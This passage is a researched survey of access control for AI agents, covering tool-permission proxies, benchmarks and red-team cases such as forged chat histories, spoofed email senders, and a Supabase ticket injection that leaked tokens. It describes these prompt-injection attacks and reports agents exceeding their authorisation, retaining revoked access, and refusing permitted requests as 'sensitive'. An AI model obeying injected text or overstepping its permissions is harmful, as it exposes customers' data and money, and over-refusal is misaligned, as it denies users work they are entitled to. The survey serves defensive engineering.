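When the model calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool against the same policy again before passing the call on. This second check is necessary because a model can name a tool that was not on its list. It may invent the name or find it in text that an attacker has planted. If the server ran any call with a valid name, hiding a tool would only make its name harder to guess.

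In a test on one machine, the proxy's processing of a request for the tool list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. Uppala estimates that a written list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

The zeros in the first table follow from this design and don't measure how the models behave. They hold for any model, as long as the tokens and the registry are trustworthy. The proxy gives no protection if an attacker steals the signing key or tampers with the registry, or if one assistant hands a job to another with wider rights. It would also let through a tool with the wrong tag.

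A web form with the same tools and account would also have made the refund, with no model to persuade. The underlying fault in Uppala's scenario is therefore that the analytics assistant had rights it did not need. The proxy removes those rights, whereas a more obedient model would only use them less often.

### The effect of a forced choice

The settings in the main test required the models to call a tool, so they could not decline a request. A model could obey the rule only by calling a permitted tool that did not fit the request. Most deployed assistants can answer in words instead, so the rates of 4 to 37 per cent may overstate how often they would break such a rule.

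Uppala also ran a test in which the models could choose to call no tool, but with different requests. All 240 were benign, and the permitted tools could satisfy 140 of them. With the list in its prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99 per cent of the 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. It may simply have been reluctant to use tools, since it made exactly the right call for only 19 per cent of the other 140.

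The smaller models were more likely to call a tool when a request was impossible. With the list in the prompt, Llama called no tool in 13 per cent of these requests and Qwen in 35 per cent. Hiding the forbidden tools raised these figures to 29 and 86 per cent. Llama still called a tool in the other 71 per cent, but the proxy limited it to permitted tools, which could not do what the user wanted.

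Neither test covers a hostile request to a model that is free to decline, which is the usual situation in a real attack. The models are also small and dated, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from 2024 and Haiku 4.5 from 2025. Uppala tried only one wording of the rule and acknowledges that a better prompt might improve the results.

### Permissions in a database

Real permissions are often more detailed than a list of tools. An office clerk may be allowed to see employees' names and departments but not the salary column in the same table. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, 2025) tested whether models can apply such rules while turning questions into SQL queries. They defined four roles for each of 233 databases from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions and databases. The first role could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only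 some columns of each table, and the fourth very little. An ordinary program labelled each question as permitted or forbidden by comparing the tables and columns the question required with the role's rights. Nobody tried to deceive the models, so any errors came from misapplying the rules.

The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they trained a model further on examples of correct answers and refusals. They scored refusals by F1, a measure that is 1 when a model refuses every forbidden question and no permitted one.

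When GPT-4o-mini had no worked examples in its prompt, adding a second model as a checker raised its score from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. Extra training gave Mistral 7B the best score on Spider, 0.93, but the same model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not been trained on.

All three designs did worse on policies averaging 22,700 characters than on policies averaging 2,700. For a single model, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.63 and leakage, the rate of wrongly permitted queries, rose from 12.8 to 19.2 per cent. With a checker, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.69 and leakage rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent. For the model given extra training, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.55 and leakage rose from 8 to 40 per cent.

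The 33 per cent leakage figure for long policies may be a share of the queries that the checker allowed. It cannot be a share of all forbidden queries, because the checker reportedly refused 97 per cent of those. Almost half of its refusals under long policies were mistaken, so it also blocked a lot of legitimate queries.

Some errors would matter in a real product regardless of the average. Mistral sometimes began its answer with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. An app that ran any SQL in the reply would have executed that query.

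The checker is also a model, so it makes errors rarer but doesn't enforce permissions. The policies in BIRD were already written as GRANT statements, the commands that tell a PostgreSQL database who may read what. If an app ran each query under the user's own database role, PostgreSQL would reject the forbidden ones regardless of any model's output. Klisura and colleagues argue that models need some awareness of permissions as well as external checks. Their argument is strongest for a model trained on an organisation's private records, because it might repeat them from memory without querying the database, and the database's permissions would then not apply.

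### Newer models

Siu and colleagues come closest to repeating Uppala's test on newer models. They tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Most of the models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were released in early 2026. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, but a field supplied by the software made it permitted in one and forbidden in the other. A model passed only if it acted on the permitted request and held back on the forbidden one, so refusing everything scored zero. The models could choose not to call any tool.

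With no information about permissions, the models did not act on 40 per cent of forbidden requests. That figure rose to 83 per cent when the system prompt listed what the session allowed, and to 86 per cent when the software also labelled who had written each document. Written permissions clearly give a model useful information, but even with the labels added, about one forbidden request in seven still went through.

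The models also failed to complete 37 to 39 per cent of permitted requests, however much information about permissions they had. In 22 per cent of 500 audited failures, the model refused an authorised request on the grounds that the material, such as personnel data, was sensitive. Some of the other failures came from limits in the test software, so the rate of unnecessary refusals is lower than 37 to 39 per cent.

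Results differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 and three other models held back on 98 to 100 per cent of forbidden requests but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of permitted requests but held back on only 32 per cent of forbidden ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that a check in code that blocked every forbidden call would raise the share of pairs passed from 49 to 63 per cent. The remaining failures would be permitted requests that the models did not complete, which no access control can fix.

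The researchers also placed false permissions or false source labels inside documents. The models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. The forgeries were simple, and a determined attacker might do better.

When nobody is attacking, an exact list of permitted tools can work very well. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, between June and August 2026 on everyday requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. Without a list, the models called about 1.7 times as many tools as the request needed. With a list of exactly the tools needed, they made almost no unnecessary calls to private data. But when the list also included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. A list based on someone's job will nearly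 always have spare tools, because it has to cover everything that person might ask for.

Models follow limits stated in ordinary language less reliably than exact lists. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, 286 tasks designed so that the software did not block the unauthorised action. The models exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model and its settings. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

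Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with useful but unauthorised shortcuts. The models that were best at finishing tasks took a shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Because most limits were unstated, the result is weak evidence about exact lists, but it gives developers no reason to expect stronger models to work out the limits for themselves.

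### Misusing a permitted tool

Hiding forbidden tools does not control how an assistant uses the permitted ones. Uppala's proxy checks whether an assistant's role allows it to call a tool, but does not check the values in the call. It would let a payments assistant send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, as in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, unless the developer added a separate check on the account number.

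*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tests a similar gap. Its assistants had legitimate access to private data and tools, and an explicit policy on how they could use the data. When pressured to break the policy, they did so in 40 of 90 restricted sessions by putting data into the values of tool calls. A proxy that checked only tool names would have allowed those calls.

Blocking tools one at a time can also leave another way to do the same thing. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's agent software in which a user asks an assistant to put a customer file into a folder that an outside vendor copies every night. One policy blocks the tool that moves files into the folder, but the assistant can still put the data there with its tools for copying or writing files. The other policy blocks every tool that can write to the folder, but it protects only that folder. To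 stop the same data from leaving by email, the developer would need to control where data may flow, as CaMeL does.

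## Customer-service chatbots that accept claimed identities and forged histories

If customers log in before they open a support chat, the session identifies them. But many companies also offer support to people who are not logged in, through a public web chat, an email address or a phone line. In these channels, the software relies on weaker evidence, such as a sender's address or a one-time code, or the developer tells the model to verify customers itself.

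### Leaving the check to the model

Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* describes a test by the security company Tenable, whose researchers built a travel-booking assistant in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents without writing code. The assistant had strict instructions to verify customers' identities before disclosing information or changing a booking, but the researchers talked it into revealing full payment card details and cutting the price of a trip to €0. The model could make this mistake only because the design left authentication to it.

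*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in eight simulated settings, including a support desk where someone claims a false identity to get a refund. Across all eight settings, attacks succeeded in 26.9 per cent of runs without an active user and in 41.1 per cent when a simulated user took part. The simulated user was usually not the attacker, and the two set-ups differed in several other ways, so the increase does not measure persuasion alone.

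The benchmark's scoring suggests a better design for the support desk. After each run, ordinary code searches the refund log for any refund without a recorded verification, whatever the assistant told the customer. A real shop could run the same check before it pays a refund, as long as code, not the model, records the verification.

### An inbox open to everyone

Some support agents do not try to identify the sender. In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read requests in a customer inbox, looked up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm and emailed the request to a suitable consultant, with no employee involved. *AgentFlayer* describes how the security company Zenity built and attacked a simplified copy of this agent, without affecting McKinsey's own agent or its customers' data.

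The copy had a file that listed the employee responsible for each customer, a tool for reading records in the customer database Salesforce, and a tool for sending emails. Any email to the inbox started the agent, so an attack would not have required anyone at the company to click on anything. Zenity's first emails got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. Using those names, the researchers then got it to send them the whole customer file, which had about ten rows, and dozens of Salesforce records. The second part of Zenity's *AgentFlayer* estimates that the agent could have leaked about 100 rows of a longer file at a time.

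The main fault was in the agent's permissions, which made it a confused deputy. A web form that let any visitor search the customer database and email the results to any address would have leaked the same records. Zenity's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* similarly calls the agent misconfigured because it gave untrusted users the benefit of privileged permissions. The agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so a rule in code limiting its emails to company addresses would have kept the records inside the company even after the attacker misled the model.

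Agents often have an input filter, which checks incoming messages for attacks, and an output filter, which checks the reply. But "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools", Zenity researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat said at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). In the demonstration, the model retrieved the records with one tool and sent them out with another. Once the attacker's email had passed the input filter, nothing checked the model's requests to the database.

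### What Microsoft fixed

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that it was mainly an added classifier that recognises prompt injections. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity expects differently worded ones to get through. This is plausible, although Zenity's published account includes no successful attack after the fix.

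The number of agents at risk is also uncertain. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reported that more than 3,500 public agents remained open to similar attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about the Black Hat talk, uses this figure for the number of Copilot Studio agents that Zenity found on the internet, and does not claim that Zenity tested them all.

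Microsoft has since added a check at the point Sharbat identified. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot Studio can send each planned tool call, along with its values and the results of earlier steps, to the security product Defender, which allows or blocks the call before it runs. In one of Microsoft's examples, which closely resembles Zenity's attack, a stranger's email prompts a finance agent to search its files and send out what it finds.

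This check supplements the default filters, and Microsoft recommends it to organisations with advanced security needs. Defender evaluates the apparent intent of an action as well as its destination, so the check is not a fixed rule like a list of permitted recipients. Microsoft describes three attacks that the check blocks but gives no error rates. Zenity sells a similar product, so like Microsoft it has a commercial interest in this kind of solution.

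Another of Microsoft's examples is a public support chatbot that requires no login and has customer information in its knowledge base. Blocking suspicious tool calls does not fix the underlying problem there. At the same conference, Rich Harang of Nvidia gave developers the rule "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". A company that follows this rule would not give customer records to a bot that anyone can question.

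Zenity advises listing the exact email addresses that can trigger an agent. This suits an internal agent, but not a customer inbox, which has to accept email from new customers. The list also works only if the software can tell who really sent an email.

### Email as proof of identity

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, examined that problem in a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. His work on support agents earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends through bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay for reports of security faults. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) mix real cases with illustrations. Their account shows what can go wrong but not how often, because they do not name the support services or say how many resisted.

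The sender's address on an email is text the sender fills in, like the return address on an envelope. One support bot let customers continue a chat by email but did not properly check who was writing. When De Ceukelaire sent an email with another customer's address as the sender, the bot treated it as coming from that customer. The flaw was in the company's code, which accepted an unverified address as proof of identity. A more cautious model would have helped little, because a forged address looks the same as a genuine one.

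The same bot could email transcripts. Many chat services have this feature, which sends a copy of the conversation, including anything the visitor typed, from the company's own address. The code accepted the attacker's claim about who was writing, so De Ceukelaire could forge the sender and use the feature to send the customer a phishing message, a fake message meant to trick its reader. It would have come from the real support address, which the customer would have trusted. The model helped by following a simple prompt, but the feature would have copied the attacker's words anyway. According to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, security teams often regard a transcript feature as harmless on its own.

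A forged sender is more dangerous when the bot can read bills or transfer money. Replies normally go to the real customer, but some bots also copied in other addresses that the attacker had included in the email. These bots' code let whoever made the request choose who received the private answer, much as Instagram's recovery tool did with its reset links.

An email can carry more than one sender address, so stricter email checks can fail if two programs read different ones. In one attack, the mail system verified an address that the attacker owned, and the agent's software then looked up the account under the victim's address. This was again a coding error, which a developer could fix by using the verified address for both steps.

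An email that passes every check may still not express its sender's wishes. For example, an automatic out-of-office reply comes from the account owner's real mail server, but it can repeat words from the message that triggered it, which an attacker may have written. The checks work correctly in this case, but they establish only where a message came from, and designers are wrong to treat that as evidence of what the owner wants. The model also makes an error when it treats an automatic reply as a request.

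### One-time codes and phone calls

Some agents ask for a second proof of identity before they do anything sensitive. One that De Ceukelaire tested would change a phone number only after the customer entered a code sent to their email address, and it limited the number of guesses. However, it counted guesses separately for each spelling of the address, although the mail system delivered them all to the same mailbox. An attacker could get three more guesses by changing the spelling. This is an ordinary software flaw, and either counting guesses for each account or issuing a new one-time code after each attempt would fix it.

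If the chat is well protected, an attacker can try the phone line. Automated phone systems often recognise customers by the number they call from, which a caller can fake. Others ask for facts such as a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over one account by trying those digits until a set worked, which did not require a language model to make a mistake. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and a system that resets its count of failed guesses with each call cannot stop someone who keeps ringing back.

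In another attack, the attacker proves their own identity but receives someone else's data. They use an email address containing extra text that mail servers ignore. The agent's software puts the whole address into a request to the back end, which reads the extra text as a second address and returns the profile for that address. As in SQL injection, the code fails to separate a value from the structure of a command. The developer can encode the address so that the back end treats all of it as a value.

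The model is more at fault when it treats an email as a standing instruction. A company's support inbox may also receive login codes for the company's accounts with other services. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attacker who emails the inbox posing as such a service and tells the agent what to do with the service's next message. The attacker then requests a genuine login code, which the agent forwards to them. Although code failed to catch the forged sender, it was the model that followed the stranger's instruction.

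### Approvals that the attacker wrote

Companies often require an employee to approve refunds and other risky actions, but this protects them only if the record of approvals is genuine. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a support console that reconstructed a case's history from the earlier messages quoted in an email. An email's sender can edit or invent the quoted text. An attacker included an invented reply in which the company approved a $4,200 refund. The console displayed it as a message from staff, and the agent took it for an internal approval and issued the refund.

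The first mistake was in the code, which presented a customer's text as an employee's. The model then made a second mistake by relying on the thread, although it could not tell that the approval was false. If the refund tool had checked the company's own records, it would have found no approval.

An attacker can also deceive the employee who approves the agent's response. An email may contain a formatted version, which the employee's mail program displays, and a plain version, which the agent processes. If the two differ, the employee may approve a response to a message they have never seen.

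### Histories stored in the visitor's browser

Many website chatbots have the same weakness as that console. A language model does not store earlier messages, so the app has to supply the conversation again each time the visitor writes. The app can keep the history on its own server, leave it with the company that provides the model, or store it in the visitor's browser, which returns it with every new message. Visitors can rewrite a history stored in the browser because they control what the browser sends.

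Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that let small organisations put a chatbot on their website. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024. They checked 200 of these sites by hand, and 125 had a working chatbot.

Eight of the plugins, installed on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking whether anyone had changed it. This let visitors forge earlier replies by the bot. On seven of the plugins, visitors could also add system messages, which the model received alongside the developer's real system prompt. None of the eight showed the forged messages in the website owner's control panel.

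### Why the forgeries worked

Models are trained to give system messages more authority than users' messages, on the assumption that only the developer can write a system message. The eight plugins broke this assumption or a related one, that replies labelled as the model's own came from the model. According to *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025), a model's own messages in its training data are by definition correct and safe, so the model learns to trust anything labelled as its own. It is not trained to doubt these messages and cannot check whether it wrote them.

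Kaya and colleagues tried the forgeries on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each bot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1 per cent of the sites, a forged system message on 56 per cent, and a forged reply by the bot on 55 per cent. In all, they obtained prompts from 219 sites. The damage was small, because 76 per cent of the prompts were minor variations on templates and contained nothing sensitive.

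The researchers put the overall advantage at three to eight times the success of ordinary direct injection. They also ran laboratory tests on 11 models with three attacks, repeating each combination ten times. The results for the five OpenAI models, under a strict system prompt of a kind common on real sites, show why a single multiple can mislead:

| Attacker's aim | Typed as an ordinary message | Forged reply by the bot | Forged system message |
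|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Get a shop's bot to write computer code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Send a malicious link to staff through a notification tool | 0% | 34% | 40% |

With forgeries, attacks that had never worked on these models often succeeded. By contrast, the three Gemini models misused the notification tool in every run even when the attacker only typed a message, so forgery could not raise the success rate. Averaged over all 11 models, this attack succeeded less than twice as often with a forged reply as with a typed message. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

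Stricter system prompts helped with only some of the attacks. When the prompt explicitly prohibited coding, forged system messages got the OpenAI models to write code in 24 per cent of runs. The same prompt did nothing to protect the notification tool, which the models misused in 60 per cent of runs.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that a message's style affected models more than its label, since a label can have less influence than style and still matter. Kaya and colleagues' comparison also changed slightly more than the label. The typed attack put the false instructions and the final question into one message, while the forgeries separated them.

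### A software flaw that helps persuasion

The plugins' code labeled a visitor's words as coming from a more trusted speaker, and the model then gave those words more weight. Neither the flaw in the code nor the persuasion would have achieved much alone. Where the attacker could only type, the OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted most of the attacks. If the site had used a plain web form, there would have been no model to act on a forged history.

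The flaw becomes more serious as the bots gain tools. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by that April, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 bots that used them. Of these, 42 had tools built by the site's own developers. The researchers did not test those tools, but the plugin exposed descriptions that suggested functions such as order lookup and password recovery.

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight developers in October 2024. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its servers. The second most popular remained vulnerable, though it began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. Its developer replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". To that extent the open history was a design choice, and a developer cannot fix it without changing how the product works. The other six developers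 had not fixed the flaw when the study appeared. The seven unrepaired plugins were on roughly 5,700 sites in April 2025.

### Customer reviews as instructions

Visitors can also influence a site's chatbot without altering the conversation history. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the site's pages for the bot to use in its answers, and they do not separate the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. Kaya and colleagues examined 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews on their product pages, and 13 had bots that could repeat details from the reviews when asked.

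About 13 per cent of the shops had therefore exposed their bots to text from third parties. The researchers planted no text themselves, so the figure measures how many shops were open to indirect injection, not how many were attacked. It is probably too low, because they asked each bot at most five questions and some bots refused to discuss customers.

Seven plugins passed the collected text to the model as system messages, so a reviewer could give the model instructions with the developer's authority without tampering with a request. In the laboratory, attacks succeeded up to five times as often when the text was inserted in unsafe ways as when it was labelled as the output of a tool. Even with that label and a strict system prompt, attacks succeeded in about 5 to 10 per cent of runs.

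Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a case in which a visitor commented on a company's forum about a discount code that did not exist. The company's software copied the comment into the support agent's knowledge base, so the agent could cite it to customers as official information. The code treated everything on the company's own domain as trustworthy, and nothing in the model's input showed that a stranger had written the comment.

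Kaya and colleagues built a program that finds the sections of a page where users can write, so that developers can exclude them. On ten shops, it found every such section and wrongly marked one other, for about five cents a page. They also used a model to add warnings to the instructions for each tool, which reduced successful attacks by 40 to 75 per cent. The conference reviewers said it was unclear how well either defence would withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

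### Signed histories and identity from the session

Two deterministic controls offer a more reliable fix for forged histories. The server can store the conversation and accept only the new message from the browser, which it always labels as the user's. If the history has to pass through the browser, the server can sign it by computing a short code from the text and a secret key. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the history if the codes do not match. The signature should cover the whole conversation in order, since an attacker could otherwise remove a message or reuse a genuine one from another chat.

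Signatures guarantee only that the record is authentic. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on protecting conversation histories, points out that such a check cannot establish whether the stored content is true. If a customer falsely types that a manager has approved a refund, the server will preserve and sign that claim. Signatures would not have stopped Zenity's attack either, because its emails were an accurate record of what the attacker had written.

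Code can protect against false identity claims by taking the account number from the login session, as the online shop's safer order tool does. This would have made the address with extra text return the attacker's own profile, and Tenable's researchers could not have obtained another customer's card details by persuasion. They might still have got the free trip, because the booking price is a separate value that code must also control.

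Email and phone calls have no login session, so a company can let its agent answer general questions there and send customers a login link for anything that concerns an account. This is less convenient, and people who have lost access to their accounts still need a separate recovery process.

A session also does not protect a logged-in customer who asks about a product whose reviews contain a hidden instruction, because any resulting tool call will carry the right account number.

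## Workplace agents that act through their own accounts

Inside a company, the software around an assistant can usually identify who is asking. For example, employees log in to Slack, a workplace chat service, before messaging an assistant there, and Slack supplies the sender's identity with each message. But the assistant often connects to other systems, such as email or the personnel database, through a service account, so those systems receive the assistant's identity but not the employee's.

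When an assistant uses its own account, every check in the back end can work correctly and still let the wrong person see the data. The database verifies the service account's password, finds that the account may read the salary table, and returns the salaries. Its log records that the assistant read them, but not for whom.

Developers choose this design because a single account is quick to set up and works for every employee. In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in NIST's *Back to the Future* that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version running. A developer can make a service account safer by having each tool's code take the asker's identity from Slack and filter the results, as the online shop's safer order tool does. But the developer then has to copy the back end's rules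 into every tool, and one tool without the filter exposes everything the account can read.

### The same question through two accounts

Suppose a firm keeps its salaries in this table:

| Employee | Manager | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Carla | £41,000 |
| Ben | Carla | £44,000 |
| Carla | Dev | £62,000 |
| Dev | none | £90,000 |

Employees may see their own row, and managers may also see the rows of people who report directly to them. The database enforces this with row-level security, a feature that attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every query. A query returns only the rows for which the rule is true, which here means

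employee = requester, or manager = requester.

Ben asks the assistant what everyone earns, and the model writes a query for all names and salaries. Carla and Dev ask the same question and the model writes the same query. The rows they get back depend on the account:

| Who asks | Rows returned through the service account | Rows returned through delegated permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev | Ben |
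| Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Dev | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev | Carla, Dev |

The service account is useful only if it is exempt from the rule. It manages no one and has no salary, so it would get no rows under the rule. A developer who sees an empty result during testing is strongly tempted to exempt the account.

Delegated permission can produce misleading answers. If Ben asks for the firm's average salary, the database averages the only row he is allowed to see and returns £44,000, when the true figure is £59,250. Unless the tool marks the result as partial, the model may present Ben's own salary as the firm's average.

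The firm might therefore let everyone see averages computed through an account with wider access, but an average can also reveal what one person earns. The average for Carla's two reports, Ben and Ana, is £42,500, so Ben can double it, subtract his own £44,000 and learn that Ana earns £41,000. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a system should decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. Row-level security does not decide this, because its rule covers access to rows, not what somebody can work out from an average.

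### A month of attacks on two Slack agents

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster Beede presented at DEF CON in August 2026, describes a month-long red-team exercise in which testers had permission to attack two agents in everyday use. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped programmers. Such agents often connect to email, video meetings, code on GitHub and internal documents.

The agents acted with the permissions of over-privileged service accounts instead of those of the employee who made the request. This made them confused deputies, as in the salary example, but in a working company. A plain web form connected to the same accounts would have had the same fault.

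In threads with several participants, testers also got an agent to leak other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Beede calls this context confusion. Slack labels each message with its author, but the model can still lose track of whose request it is serving. If the model's reading of the thread determines whose mailbox the tool opens, a colleague can influence that choice by what they write. Developers could take the choice away from the model by having code read the sender's identity from the message that triggered the agent.

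Beede also reports that an agent kept its access to GitHub after a user had explicitly disconnected it. The abstract gives no cause, but at least two ordinary explanations are possible. The agent may have stored a token, a digital pass that GitHub continued to accept, or it may have had a second route to the same data through its own account. In either case, the user had reason to believe that the permission was gone.

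The testers used prompt injection to misuse tools and to obtain part of a service account's credentials. They also tricked the agent into posting a fully formatted phishing message in a channel that reached all staff. Employees would have had more reason to trust that message than a stranger's email, since it came from the company's own assistant. Delegated permission would have stopped the post only if the person asking had no right to post in that channel. A rule in code that kept the agent out of company-wide channels would have stopped it regardless of who asked.

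Beede's abstract establishes that these failures occurred in two production systems, but not how common they are elsewhere. It gives no success rates and does not describe what the agents' owners fixed.

### A chatbot with a database behind it

A service account can also expose data to people outside the company. Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* describes how a researcher for the security-testing company examined a client's chatbot, which passed questions to several specialised agents. An input filter rejected anything that appeared malicious, and for hours the researcher made no progress. Then the researcher noticed that the server's reply contained the results of all the earlier attempts, and that a few had worked, although repeating them failed.

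The filter screened messages by their apparent intent. The researcher combined an ordinary question about the organisation's projects with a harmless-looking request for the structure of a database table, and the chatbot returned the table's columns. No further damage was proven, as an attempt to run commands on the server ended in timeouts.

Synack's researcher classes the fault as prompt injection and excessive agency, not SQL injection, because the user sent no SQL to the database. That reason is slightly oversimplified, since the user's message to the chatbot did include a short database command. The classification is still right, because a parameterised query would not have helped when the agent's job was to run queries.

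The main fault lay in the database account's rights, since a web form that ran visitors' queries under the same account would have disclosed the same columns. A better filter would have made the attack harder to find without changing those rights. Singh and colleagues likewise match excessive agency to two long-established categories of software weakness, missing authorisation and missing authentication. Limiting the account to the few tables the chatbot needed, with no right to inspect their structure, would have been a deterministic control.

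### The key that skipped row-level security

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and offers row-level security for them. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis showed how an assistant could bypass this protection. Willison (2025) quotes the scenario, in which a developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through an MCP server, with a privileged key called service_role. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions to the assistant.

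The assistant followed the attacker's instructions. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the assistant read every row of a private table of access tokens and wrote them into the support thread, where the attacker could see them by refreshing the page. The attacker never had an account with access to that table.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". Pomerium, which sells access-control software, called row-level security irrelevant to the case. Both are correct, because the database applied its rules as configured, and the configuration exempts service_role from them. Supabase acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. It also wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the attack is known only as a demonstration.

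Unlike the salary question, this attack needed a model, since a web page listing the tickets would only have displayed the attacker's text. But the key determined how much the model could expose. If the assistant had read tickets under a role that could open only the ticket table, the same text would not have exposed any tokens. Giving the assistant the developer's own rights might not have helped, since a developer can often read every table.

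Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to obey commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to mislead, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase also offered a read-only mode, which would have prevented the assistant from writing the tokens into the thread. The company still considered prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

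Supabase's firmest advice was never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live database with real customers' records. A developer can test on a copy with invented or anonymised records instead. For live data, Supabase planned an MCP server that would use a database's existing permissions and row-level rules, along with access tokens restricted to particular tools and data. The assistant would then be subject to the row-level rules that service_role bypasses.

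### A token that names the user and the agent

Delegated permission generally relies on OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. Many people have used it without noticing, for example when they let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply OAuth to agents. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

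In the salary example, the assistant sends Ben's browser to the company's authorisation server. Ben logs in there, so the assistant never receives his password, and he approves the access it has requested. The server then gives the assistant a code. The assistant proves its own identity with a separate credential and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the salary database with each request.

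The token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | What it allows the database to do |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ben | Apply the row rule with Ben as the requester |
| Client | The pay assistant | Refuse requests that this agent may not make, and log its name |
| Audience | The salary database | Reject tokens meant for another service |
| Scope | Read salaries | Refuse changes, even ones that Ben could make himself |
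| Expiry | Ten minutes from now | Reject a stolen copy after that time |

Kasselman and colleagues require the service that receives the token to consider both the user and the agent when it decides. A cautious service would allow a request only if

(user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

and the scope covers the action. The first condition rules out the confused deputy that lets Ben read Dev's salary. The second prevents a pay assistant from opening Ben's email merely because Ben can.

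The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. Ordinary code attaches the token to the request after the model has chosen the tool, so an attacker cannot talk the model into revealing it. Under that rule, Beede's testers could not have extracted part of a credential from the model itself. The draft calls permanent keys unsuitable for agents because anyone who finds one can use it and because the key does not identify who is using it.

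Short token lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails, but they do not make revocation immediate. A service can check some tokens without contacting the authorisation server, and may keep accepting such a token after it is revoked, until it expires. Alternatively, the service can check with the server that the token is still active, which requires an extra request. Kasselman and colleagues also want services to exchange notices when someone withdraws access, and to stop using any stored tokens that the notice covers.

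### When there is no single user

Delegation requires a person who asks, approves and receives the answer, and a nightly job that totals the payroll has no such person. The job needs all four rows, so a service account is the right choice, provided the job has its own and does not share it with the assistant that answers Ben. The account should have only the permissions the job requires.

Manually creating such an account for each of thousands of short-lived agents would be slow, so companies could go back to using one powerful, shared account. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, proposes that an administrator instead give a single approval to the platform that runs the agents. The platform then confirms each agent's identity using an identifier that it never reuses, and the service's own policy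 determines what the agent may do. The November draft is exploratory and has no formal standing at the IETF.

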